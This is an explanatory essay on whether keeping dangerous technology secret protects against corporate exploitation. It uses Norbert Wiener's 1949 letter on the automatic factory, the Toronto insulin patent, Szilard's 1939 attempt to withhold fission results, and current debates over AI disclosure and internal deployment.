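# Secrecy and Disclosure of Dangerous Technology: Does Keeping It Secret Protect Against Corporate Exploitation?

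## What the argument claims

People who find or build a dangerous technology sometimes keep it secret or share it only with parties they choose, as nuclear physicists did in the 1930s and AI companies do now. The *holder of the secret* is the person, company or state that has the knowledge and decides who else gets it. Many holders have worried about enemy states, criminals or terrorists. Some have worried about *corporate exploitation*, meaning an ordinary firm's use of a technology for profit in ways that harm workers, customers or the public.

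The argument that secrecy protects against corporate exploitation has no standard text. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest to stating it in full, in a 1949 letter about the automatic factory. Much of the later writing on risky research deals with deliberate misuse instead. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a careful framework for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, but leaves out unemployment and other structural effects. Much of its reasoning still applies to firms, sometimes with awkward results.

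### Three premises

As a case for silence, the argument runs like this:

1. Firms that learn of the technology will exploit it.
2. Keeping it from them delays them long enough to matter.
3. Whoever holds the secret will not do the same or worse.

Secrecy protects the public only if all three hold.

The argument's distrust of firms is the easiest part to accept. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures would not change this. A California Assembly analysis of an AI safety bill quotes the letter. But the signatories wanted companies to share more of what they know about AI's risks, so distrust of firms does not by itself favour secrecy.

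A firm that expects to profit from a technology also has a reason to look for it, so how long secrecy protects against exploitation depends on how soon others will rediscover the technology. *Independent rediscovery* means that someone outside the secret finds the same thing without a leak. If a firm is a year away from doing so, the inventor's silence keeps the technology from that firm for a year at most.

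Shevlane and Dafoe treat rediscovery as one form of "counterfactual possession", in which the attacker gets the knowledge even though the researcher never publishes. They argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it alone. Applied to firms, this reasoning suggests that secrecy is poorly targeted, because a company with a large research laboratory may well be able to make the discovery itself. Secrecy would then mostly hold back smaller firms, including some that might have competed with the large one.

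Researchers often go further and say that publishing does no harm because another group is about to publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for an individual researcher to publish. They say she should ask what rule she would want the whole field to follow. This is a good reply where the field is small and its members can agree on a rule, but a weaker one where a firm outside the agreement is doing the same work.

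The claim about delay depends on how well the secret is kept. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) describes how one institute's restraint can fail when another institute makes the same discovery and publishes it, or when an insider ignores a non-disclosure agreement to gain a competitive edge. The paper concludes that in many cases the methods will eventually spread, and it recommends a combination of restricting knowledge, preparing society for it, and leaving some research undone.

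Whether a delay is "long enough to matter" depends on what someone does with the time. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Remedies for corporate exploitation are mostly laws, regulators and labour agreements, which are closer to replacing the locks than to patching software. A few months of secrecy will rarely be enough, and no amount will help if nobody outside the group keeping the secret knows that a law is needed.

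Secrecy leaves open who checks the holder of the technology. An inventor who stays silent and stops work needs little checking, but a company that stays silent and keeps building may be the kind of firm the argument warns about.

### From silence to full publication

*Controlled disclosure* means telling chosen parties about a technology, or giving them access to it, on set terms and at a set time. *Uncontrolled disclosure* means that anyone who wants the knowledge can get it, through open publication, a leak or theft. A holder can also choose an option between full secrecy and full publication, such as sharing the technology with a restricted group or releasing it in stages, as OpenAI did with a text-generating model in 2019.

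Some arrangements along this range have their own names. An *embargo* is an agreed period in which people told of a danger stay silent while they prepare a remedy. A *defender-first window* is a period in which selected defenders have a technology before its general release, or before others match it. At the open end, a model has *open weights* if its developer releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that anyone can download and run it.

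*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" to order such options. Keivan Navaie designed it for the evidence behind AI safety research (code, data, model weights, test results), but the levels fit technologies in general fairly well.

| Position on the range | Who has the knowledge | Nearest level on Navaie's ladder |
|---|---|---|
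| Silence | The holder alone | None |
| Closed circle | Parties the holder has chosen | L2, controlled access: vetted outsiders receive sensitive material on agreed terms |
| Staged release | More people at each stage | L3, delayed release: the holder announces the restriction and its reasons now, and releases the material once the risk falls or safeguards exist |
| Full publication | Anyone | L0, public; or L1, public with dangerous details removed |

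None of the levels of disclosure allows complete silence, so even a researcher who delays release must announce that the material exists and explain why she is withholding it. This is a real drawback for an inventor who fears corporate exploitation, because the news that something is possible may be all the encouragement a competitor needs. But the announcement also lets everyone else challenge the decision. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) takes a stricter view of techniques that could kill large numbers of people, and would keep the number of people who have them as small as possible.

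Navaie also has an answer to the question of who checks the holder. A committee would decide on each restriction, made up of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would write down:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how large the harm is
- whether redaction or limited access would be enough
- which level of the ladder applies
- when to look at the decision again

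The members would sign a public log by name, and a challenge would go to a second committee with at least half new members. Navaie warns that without such a procedure, the exception for dangerous information could become a cover for selective opacity. The proposal is weaker where the knowledge is proprietary, because a company's own safety team may take the outside expert's seat, although claims about reducing catastrophic risk still require a named external reviewer.

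### Inventors' silence, state classification and trade secrecy

People often conflate kinds of secrecy that different parties keep for different purposes. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists national security, trade secrets and scientific research as separate domains where the ethics of disclosure is contested and depends on context.

An inventor's silence is a private decision that keeps a discovery secret only until the inventor talks or someone else makes the same discovery. Silence gives the inventor no claim against a firm that makes the discovery independently, and such a firm may even try to patent it.

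State classification has the force of law. The White House's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) set out a uniform American system with the stated purpose of protecting citizens, democratic institutions and homeland security. Officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they determine that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Corporate profit is not part of that test. Classification may keep a technology from firms as a side effect, but a government can also share classified work with the contractors it picks.

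*Trade secrecy* is a firm's legal right to keep commercially valuable knowledge to itself. Here secrecy is a tool of exploitation, because it protects the firm's lead over competitors and lets the firm withhold information that workers, customers or regulators would need to object.

Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation) lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit, and must keep the full text for five years. This is better than an unexplained gap, but readers see only the stated reason and cannot check whether a passage redacted for "public safety" was also commercially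 valuable. Navaie's ladder has a similar weakness because it uses one mechanism for both dangerous information and commercial confidentiality.

### Control without secrecy: the insulin patent

A holder can restrain firms without hiding anything from them. The University of Toronto did so with insulin in the 1920s.

In January 1922 doctors at Toronto General Hospital gave a pancreas extract to Leonard Thompson, a young diabetic close to death, and he recovered. The extract was dangerous if badly made. James Collip, the biochemist who had purified it, had suggested that he could patent the method himself, and a University of Toronto account describes fears that he would take it back to Alberta. His colleagues drew up an agreement that month to prevent this. In April the research team wrote to the university's president to propose a patent that would serve only to stop others from taking one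 out. Once the team had published the details, anyone could make the extract and nobody could secure a "profitable monopoly", according to the letter, which appears in the University of Toronto's *The Manufacture of Insulin*. The inventors assigned the rights to the university for one dollar.

A drug company soon did what the arrangement was meant to prevent. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) traces the dispute through the correspondence. In May 1922 the university gave the American company Eli Lilly an exclusive licence for one experimental year. In September Lilly applied for a US patent on its own improved process without telling the university's insulin committee. The licence obliged Lilly to hand over foreign patents on improvements, but not American ones. The committee's patent adviser concluded that Lilly's claims would give it a monopoly on American insulin,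 however it was made.

Toronto responded by backing a rival patent application from a researcher in St Louis, and Lilly gave way. Cassier and Sinding think the company probably did not want to lose its scientific partnership with the university or fight the discoverers in public. Lilly then proposed that every future licensee put its patents into a common pool, so that no competitor could use a patent against it as it had nearly done against Toronto. The committee agreed in April 1923. It refused to extend Lilly's exclusive licence and issued licences to several firms, under which it could inspect factories, test batches, approve advertising and contest prices before a panel of auditors.

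This is decent evidence that firms will try to exploit what they learn, even when they are useful and mostly cooperative partners. It is also evidence that a legal right can restrain them where secrecy could not have. If the inventors had kept their discovery secret, patients would have had no insulin, and the inventors would have had no claim to oppose Lilly's.

The openness had limits. Cassier and Sinding describe the purification steps in the patent as fragmented and incomplete, and Lilly's research director did not want the company's detailed know-how passed to competitors. Lilly kept a lasting lead. Patent licensing also suited the danger, because insulin did harm when made badly and licence terms can be used to control manufacture. A patent offers little protection against a state or a criminal, which is one reason the US government combined ownership of atomic patents with secrecy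 after 1942.

### Two opposite harms

Premature disclosure gives knowledge to people who will misuse it before anyone has a remedy ready, such as a patch, a vaccine, a statute or a union contract. Controlled disclosure, which goes only to chosen parties, can also be premature if one of them is a firm that will act before the regulator does.

*Underground development* means building a dangerous technology in secret, out of reach of regulators, critics and the public. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted researchers to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that this would push the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it and only the least responsible practitioners would have the expertise. Kurzweil was writing about giving up research, but hiding a technology while continuing to develop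 it produces the same result more directly, without anyone else having to take over the work.

AI illustrates this harm, because a company can profit from a model that nobody outside has seen. It can do so through *internal deployment*, which means using a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that companies typically announced a leading AI capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected companies to lengthen this gap as their systems improved, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether the most powerful systems were safe. He had once opposed openness because he feared it would speed up a race between developers, but he changed his mind after coming to believe that they would race about as hard either way.

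Under his preferred compromise, the company would withhold the model weights from the public but reveal what its latest systems can do, and let outside scientists study them and criticise its safety case. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner. California's law requires less public disclosure. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, an amendment removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

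## Norbert Wiener and the automatic factory, 1947 to 1950

Norbert Wiener, who wrote the 1949 letter, was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he worked on predicting an enemy aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could aim ahead of it. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces how this predictor became Wiener's model for *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is *feedback*, in which a system measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. After the war, missile designers and manufacturers wanted Wiener's help, and he refused both.

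### Refusing the aircraft corporation

A researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft corporation asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener answered with an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947. Wiener (1947) argued that the only practical use of such missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that anyone who spread information about a weapon made its use almost certain. He did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

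Wiener's refusal withheld very little. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and he told the researcher to ask for it there. He acknowledged that the researcher could get it with enough effort and called his own protest "pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue. He was also hostile to official secrecy. He was willing to censor himself but would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". He thought that if the wartime limits on what scientists could tell one another continued in peacetime, they would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science.

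In this letter, Wiener feared the military, not corporate profit, although the man who asked for the paper worked for a company. His fear of companies became acute two years later, over a different use of the same ideas.

### A factory without employees

In the spring of 1949, General Electric (GE) approached Wiener twice, according to the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984). One GE department wanted advice on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to control motion, and another wanted him to lecture to its engineers. He turned both down. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). In the letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he said that a leading industrial corporation, which he did not name, had asked whether it should go into servomechanisms,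 and he told Reuther what his technical advice would have been.

Wiener thought the company should build a small, cheap, fast computer. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would feed it their readings as numbers. The computer's output would turn shafts that drove the machinery, and sensors would send the shafts' positions back so that the system could correct its own errors. A specialist would adapt the machine to a particular job by writing its instructions, which Wiener called "taping".

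In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described how a car factory could position a drill automatically. A photoelectric device could use spots of paint on the frame to guide the drill to roughly the right place, and the drill would then come to rest against a smooth metal lug left on the frame as a reference point. He also answered the objection that computers cost too much. The large ones of the time cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that paid for new design work. He thought a smaller one for factory control would probably cost a few thousand in moderate production. Taping (programming) was skilled work, but a factory would need to do most of it only once. He expected the machines to take over much clerical work too.

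Wiener told Reuther that this would lead to the factory without employees, and that under existing industrial management the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous". He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war drew workers into the armed forces and forced industry to replace them quickly.

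### Why he wrote to a union

Wiener had refused the corporation unconditionally because he did not want to be responsible for such an outcome. But he added that refusing was not enough, because the method was so obvious that others would sooner or later urge it on industrialists, and the ideas were already "very much in the air".

So Wiener asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to form a policy, and suggested two. The union could take part in producing the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour. Or Reuther could decide that the ideas should be suppressed completely. Wiener promised to back him in either case and wanted no payment.

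If Reuther was not interested and Wiener stayed out of the work, it would be left to people who were probably less friendly to organised labour. Wiener would therefore have to look for an industrial group with as liberal and honest a labour policy as possible and give it his ideas. But he knew of no group that was both honest enough to be trusted with them and strong enough, economically and socially, to keep control of most of the results.

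That second condition is hard to meet. A well-meaning firm gives the workers little protection unless it can keep the technique from its competitors, who will otherwise use it anyway. But keeping it from them gives the firm something close to a monopoly, and the public then depends on the firm staying honest. Wiener did not mention legislation or patent licensing, which was Toronto's answer to a similar problem over insulin.

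The letter is therefore a weak case for silence and a fairly strong one for controlled disclosure. Wiener was sure of one of the argument's three premises, that firms would exploit the technology, but he doubted another, that his own silence would delay them. He proposed telling the people who stood to lose, early enough for them to act.

### Could anyone suppress it?

Two years before he offered to help Reuther suppress these ideas, Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that scientists could not suppress them. The passage was later reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948). He argued that the most scientists could do by trying was to leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He recommended that they help a large public understand the work and confine their own research to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and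 psychology.

The two positions agree that one scientist's silence does not stop anybody else. The offer of complete suppression is harder to reconcile with the book. The difference may be that in *Cybernetics* Wiener was thinking of what scientists could achieve by withholding their work, while a union with members in the car plants might have bargained against the machines or refused to run them. But he described no such plan to Reuther, and he warned him almost at once that other people might come up with the same ideas. The offer seems to reflect deference to the workers whose jobs were at stake more than confidence that suppression would succeed.

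By then there was little left to suppress, though Wiener could still withhold his own time and skill from companies. The passage in *Cybernetics* already described a computer that used photoelectric cells and strain gauges as sense organs and controlled motors by feedback. In 1949 the *New York Times* invited Wiener to write an article on his views. According to the archive Monoskop's note in *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), an editor asked for a rewrite and Wiener supplied one, but the newspaper never ran it. In the draft, which the journalist John Markoff quoted decades later, Wiener warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He gave the same warning in lectures, and Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that people had dismissed him as an alarmist.

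### What the union did

Wiener had tried other unions before Reuther's. He had spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, who gave him what he called a very intelligent and sympathetic hearing. They agreed that union officials knew a great deal about wages and working conditions but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of labour. Noble recounts that in 1949 Wiener also approached a union researcher and an official of the typographers' union, but neither approach led to anything.

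Wiener's exchange with Reuther lasted longer. SNAC's *Norbert Wiener papers*, an entry in an online archive catalogue, lists correspondence between them from 1949 to 1952. In July 1950, early in the Korean War, Wiener wrote to Reuther that some businessmen and military men saw war preparations as a chance to get rid of the unions for good. But the contact never led to the joint planning Wiener wanted, and the metalworking unions left the design of automatic machines to management.

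### What the Air Force paid for

While Wiener looked for a trustworthy owner for the automatic factory, John Parsons, who manufactured helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, was already working on a different project. He needed accurate metal templates to check the shape of the blades. His workers calculated 17 points along each curve, drew a line through them, and cut and filed the template by hand. In Noble's account, Parsons used IBM calculating machines to calculate 200 points instead, and a machinist drilled a hole at each pair of coordinates. The tolerance improved from nine thousandths of an inch to one thousandth.

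Parsons next wanted punched cards to position the tool, so that the machine would not need an operator. The Air Force was interested because its new high-speed aircraft needed wing sections that were extremely difficult to machine. On 15 June 1949, two months before Wiener wrote to Reuther, the Air Force gave Parsons a $200,000 contract to build an automatic contour-cutting machine. Parsons then asked the Servomechanisms Laboratory at MIT, where Wiener taught, for help with the controls. By July the laboratory's staff were discussing the project with IBM.

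The result was *numerical control*, in which a programmer describes a part mathematically and a coded tape directs the machine tool that cuts it. GE and others had worked on an alternative called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the tape then reproduced them. Both methods automated the cutting, but record-playback still depended on the machinist's skill, while numerical control gave the decisions to a programmer. Noble argues that this is largely why managers preferred numerical control. He also argues that the Air Force created a market that cost-conscious manufacturers would not have created themselves. According to lecture notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the military spent $62 million on development between 1949 and 1959.

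Noble wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement, and not everyone accepts his conclusions. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably strips workers of skill. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, replied that numerical control was used mostly in small job shops, where its effects were "not all that bleak".

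Even with that discount, Noble's history supports Wiener's decision to approach a union while the technology was still being developed. Engineers were working on several designs, and some suited skilled workers better than others. The union had at least one more chance to intervene. In 1960 F. P. Caruthers, the inventor of a control system that left the programming to workers on the shop floor, urged a senior UAW official to demand that employers adopt it. The official showed some interest, but the union did not follow up. Secrecy would have made this kind of intervention even harder.

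### Did the refusal delay anything?

There is no sign that Wiener's silence held back automation. At GE, the company that had approached him, an engineer named Lowell Holmes was already trying to automate machine tools. "Machines Without Men", a November 1946 *Fortune* article in which two engineers urged managers to build automatic factories, had inspired him. Parsons arrived at numerical control while working on how to measure rotor blades. A New York inventor, Emmanuel Scheyer, had applied for a patent on a related machine in 1912, originally for cutting cloth. Wiener had warned Reuther about this kind of independent rediscovery, and some of it came before his warning.

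Wiener might have saved GE some time if he had agreed to advise it, but Noble records no setback from his refusal. Wiener acted alone, whereas the physicist Leo Szilard had tried in the 1930s to bring his colleagues into an agreement. MIT drew over 90 per cent of its research support from the Department of Defense, so Wiener's abstention made little difference even at his own university. Wiener kept his word about military research and turned to medical work, including artificial limbs.

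### The forecast of mass unemployment

Wiener expected a slump that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". His estimate to Reuther put the crisis between about 1959 and 1969. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an essay for a research project on whether people can usefully prepare for AI, compares the forecast with American unemployment, which was around 6 per cent when he wrote and around 7 per cent in later decades, against 20 per cent in the Great Depression. The essay faults him for ignoring the ways an economy adjusts, such as when cheaper production in one industry frees workers for another.

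The losses were real for the people Wiener was writing to. A paper quoted in the essay estimates that the first wave of automation, from the 1960s, put more than a million factory workers out of work, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. One reader objected that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and noted that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5 to 70 per cent since 1950. The essay's author replied that longer lives, more years of education and more women in paid work explain much of that fall.

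Another reader defended Wiener, saying he meant machines that could replace ordinary brainwork, which did not yet exist. That is a fair reading of *Cybernetics*, but it does not justify the dates he gave Reuther. The defence is stronger now that software can do some of this work. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, still finds no meaningful rise in overall unemployment from automation, though he cites evidence that AI has affected the number of entry-level jobs.

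Wiener's error matters for anyone who wants to keep a technology secret because of a forecast. If he had managed to suppress automatic control, he would have held back its benefits, including relief from the repetitive factory work he disliked, to prevent a slump that did not arrive when he expected it.

Wiener grew a little less gloomy. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* he described two large meetings with business managers, many of whom seemed aware of the dangers and of their obligations to society. The historian Steve Heims, in his introduction to a later reprint, regretted the loss of the first edition's bluntness. He was not surprised that a publisher in the McCarthy years would prefer a book with less about the exploitation of technology for profit.

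## The physicists who tried to keep the chain reaction secret, 1934 to 1940

Leo Szilard tried to get scientists in several countries to agree to keep a discovery secret, which Wiener never attempted. He was a Hungarian physicist who left Berlin in 1933, soon after Hitler took power, and settled in London. He mainly feared what a hostile government would do with nuclear energy. But he also expected it to transform industry, and for a while he looked for a way to give scientists some say over its industrial use too.

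### Why physicists counted neutrons

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. A nucleus repels a proton, but a neutron can enter it. In September 1933 Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed large-scale atomic energy as moonshine. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he saw how it might work while crossing a London street. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of the two could enter another nucleus and release two more, and a large enough lump of the element would keep the reaction going by itself.

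Such a *chain reaction* can grow very fast. If it starts with one nucleus and doubles 80 times, it reaches about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. In practice some neutrons escape from the lump, and some enter nuclei that absorb them without giving any back. What matters is therefore

k = ν × p

where ν is the average number of neutrons that each splitting nucleus releases, and p is the fraction of them that go on to split another nucleus. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows.

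Szilard looked for a suitable element for five years without success. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Germany, discovered *fission*, in which a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and breaks into two large pieces. Fission releases a lot of energy, but a bomb or a power station also needs a chain reaction, which depends on ν, the number of neutrons released per fission. If ν was less than 1, no chain reaction was possible. If it was 2, half the neutrons would have to cause another fission, which looked difficult, but if it was 3.5, fewer than a third would. So Szilard most wanted to keep the value of ν from Germany.

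### The secret patent

Szilard had started by patenting the idea, applying for several British patents from March 1934. One of them, GB 630,726, described a chain reaction. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the patent to become public. He later said that the only way to prevent that was to assign it to the government.

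Szilard explained his ideas at the army's research department in Woolwich in September 1935, but the army did not want his patent. Coombes (1935), replying for the War Office, saw no reason to keep the specification secret. The Admiralty accepted the patent, and it stayed unpublished until 1949.

Szilard's patent contained little to hide. The historian Alex Wellerstein found a good idea in it among wrong ones. In Szilard's main example, carbon and beryllium exchanged neutrons through a double neutron, a particle nobody had ever detected. Szilard did not know which element would work. An early application mentioned uranium and thorium as possibilities, but he removed the passage. Wellerstein concludes that the patent did not describe a bomb, or really even a reactor.

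Wellerstein also doubts that Szilard filed the patent mainly to hide anything. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), he says that a secret patent was a way to bring the idea to British security and technical officials, who Szilard hoped would pay for research. They didn't, and in Wellerstein's view the patent achieved little except to keep Szilard interested in the subject. MIRI, an AI safety institute, studied Szilard as an early case of planning for a dangerous technology. Its *New report* (2015) treats his intent as less certain and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor attracted the military. In December 1938 Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the request by telegram.

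Szilard's letters from 1936 suggest another motive, much closer to a fear of corporate exploitation. He told the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft that he had never considered the patents his property and that physicists should not profit from them (Cockcroft and Szilard, 1936). He wrote that if nuclear physics led to an industrial revolution, scientists might use patents to gain "some measure of influence over a socially dangerous development". In a second version, six days later, he changed "socially" to "politically". He wanted men such as Rutherford, Cockcroft and Enrico Fermi to decide what to do with the patents, and he was ready to withdraw them if nobody could find a disinterested form of control.

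This is close to what Toronto did with insulin. But Toronto owned its patent and could set terms for manufacturers, whereas Szilard had given his most important patent to the Admiralty, which would have held any influence over industry that came with it.

### A closed circle of laboratories

Szilard also had a plan for controlled disclosure among laboratories that did not depend on patent law. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share results in the dangerous area only with one another.

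Leading British physicists were cool towards Szilard. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the fullest history of the episode, gives their reasons. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. They suspected he wanted patents to make money. Most also found secrecy alien to science, because they relied on open criticism to correct mistakes. Szilard correctly predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

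### January to March 1939

By January 1939 Szilard was unemployed in New York, and the discovery of fission had made a chain reaction more plausible. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, that any work on neutrons from fission should stay secret. According to Szilard, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

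The other person likely to look for the neutrons was Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who with his wife Irène Curie had discovered how to make elements artificially radioactive. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February, explaining that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be very dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He did not ask Joliot for anything definite. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back publications, and that he would send a cable if they took any steps. He called the letter a precaution and hoped it was unnecessary.

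Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his work on fission but not secrecy. The French therefore had a vague warning from Szilard and news from Fermi, the better-known physicist, that they had a competitor. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, remembered that they assumed the idea of secrecy had been dropped, so they published their results.

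Meanwhile, Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium. Radium inside a block of beryllium knocks out slow neutrons, which can split uranium. Any neutrons released by fission would be fast, so a detector could tell them apart from the slow ones that caused it. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia and saw the fast neutrons within an afternoon. Fermi's group found them by a different method. Both groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

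German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. A few days later, Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, argued with Fermi in Washington about whether to publish the papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority vote and to ask the journal to wait.

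Then they learned that *Nature* had just printed a note by Halban, Joliot and Kowarski reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons were released. He also thought that if the Americans kept their results secret, Joliot would have to do the same, since they could read his results and he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

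### The telegram and the reply

On 31 March, without waiting for Pegram, Szilard's friends sent a telegram asking whether Joliot would delay his papers too. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, signed it. Under the proposal, physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that each had a dated claim to the discovery, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts privately.

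The plan gathered support quickly. Cockcroft and Patrick Blackett promised to back it in Britain, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to go along. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build a bomb, or hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

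Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but had come too late. An American news agency, Science Service, had reported in February that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that those neutrons were of a different, harmless kind, released some seconds after fission, and that the Carnegie group had since agreed to cooperate. In his last cable, Joliot said that he had studied the question and favored publishing now.

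Weart explains this using the participants' recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact nobody had tried before. As far as they knew, only two refugees without senior posts were promoting it, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. They also expected copies circulating in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

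The French also had a financial reason to publish. They thought that nuclear power for industry was a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They needed funds to develop it, and might have trouble getting them if another laboratory published first. The same commercial promise had made Szilard want scientists to control the technology.

Science Service had added to the French team's impatience. A release in March wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result, so they could have read that they had come second when they were first. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's own account, suggests that Joliot refused to withhold publication because of one letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had agreed to do so. Weart's version is more convincing because it rests on the cables and interviews.

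### Why the pact failed

Fermi saw no point in silence once the French had published, and the French likewise saw none if the Americans were likely to publish. A laboratory that stays silent while another publishes loses the credit without keeping the discovery secret. When Wigner asked the British physicist Paul Dirac for help, he admitted that the Americans were willing to withhold their work but knew they would suffer if others published and they did not.

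An agreement like this can break down without anyone being greedy. Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he accepted the principle of an agreement and was among the first to understand the reasons for it. But each member's silence depends on trusting all the others to stay silent, and that trust is harder to maintain as the group grows. If ten laboratories each have a 95 per cent chance of staying silent, and decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 per cent. Shevlane and Dafoe advise asking what rule the whole field should follow, which would have pointed towards silence here, but Joliot did not expect the field to follow that rule.

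The secrecy also made it harder to see that the plan was working. Pegram decided after some weeks that Columbia should publish. According to Szilard, one reason was that Rabi had visited Illinois and found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results. Rabi took this as proof that the secret was out, but Szilard had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. Pegram also did not know how many other people had joined the plan.

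Joliot raised a more basic difficulty in his letter. He wrote that an agreement would be effective only if it covered every laboratory likely to work on the question. Some of those laboratories were in Germany, and Szilard's whole purpose was to keep the results from them. Including them would have defeated that purpose, but if they were left out, they could make the discovery themselves and publish it.

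Szilard kept adjusting the terms of his secrecy proposal. The 1939 version protected scientists' credit for discovering something first, which the 1935 version had not. He later suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. These changes were sensible, but they would not have satisfied a laboratory that expected a rival to publish the following week.

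### What the French figure set off

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* a second paper, published on 22 April, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so their estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. At about the same time, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office in Berlin that the latest nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and that the first country to use it would have a lead the others could not overcome. The letter reached Kurt Diebner, a physicist in army ordnance, who took it to Hans Geiger, the inventor of the radiation counter. Geiger recommended the research, and the army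 went ahead.

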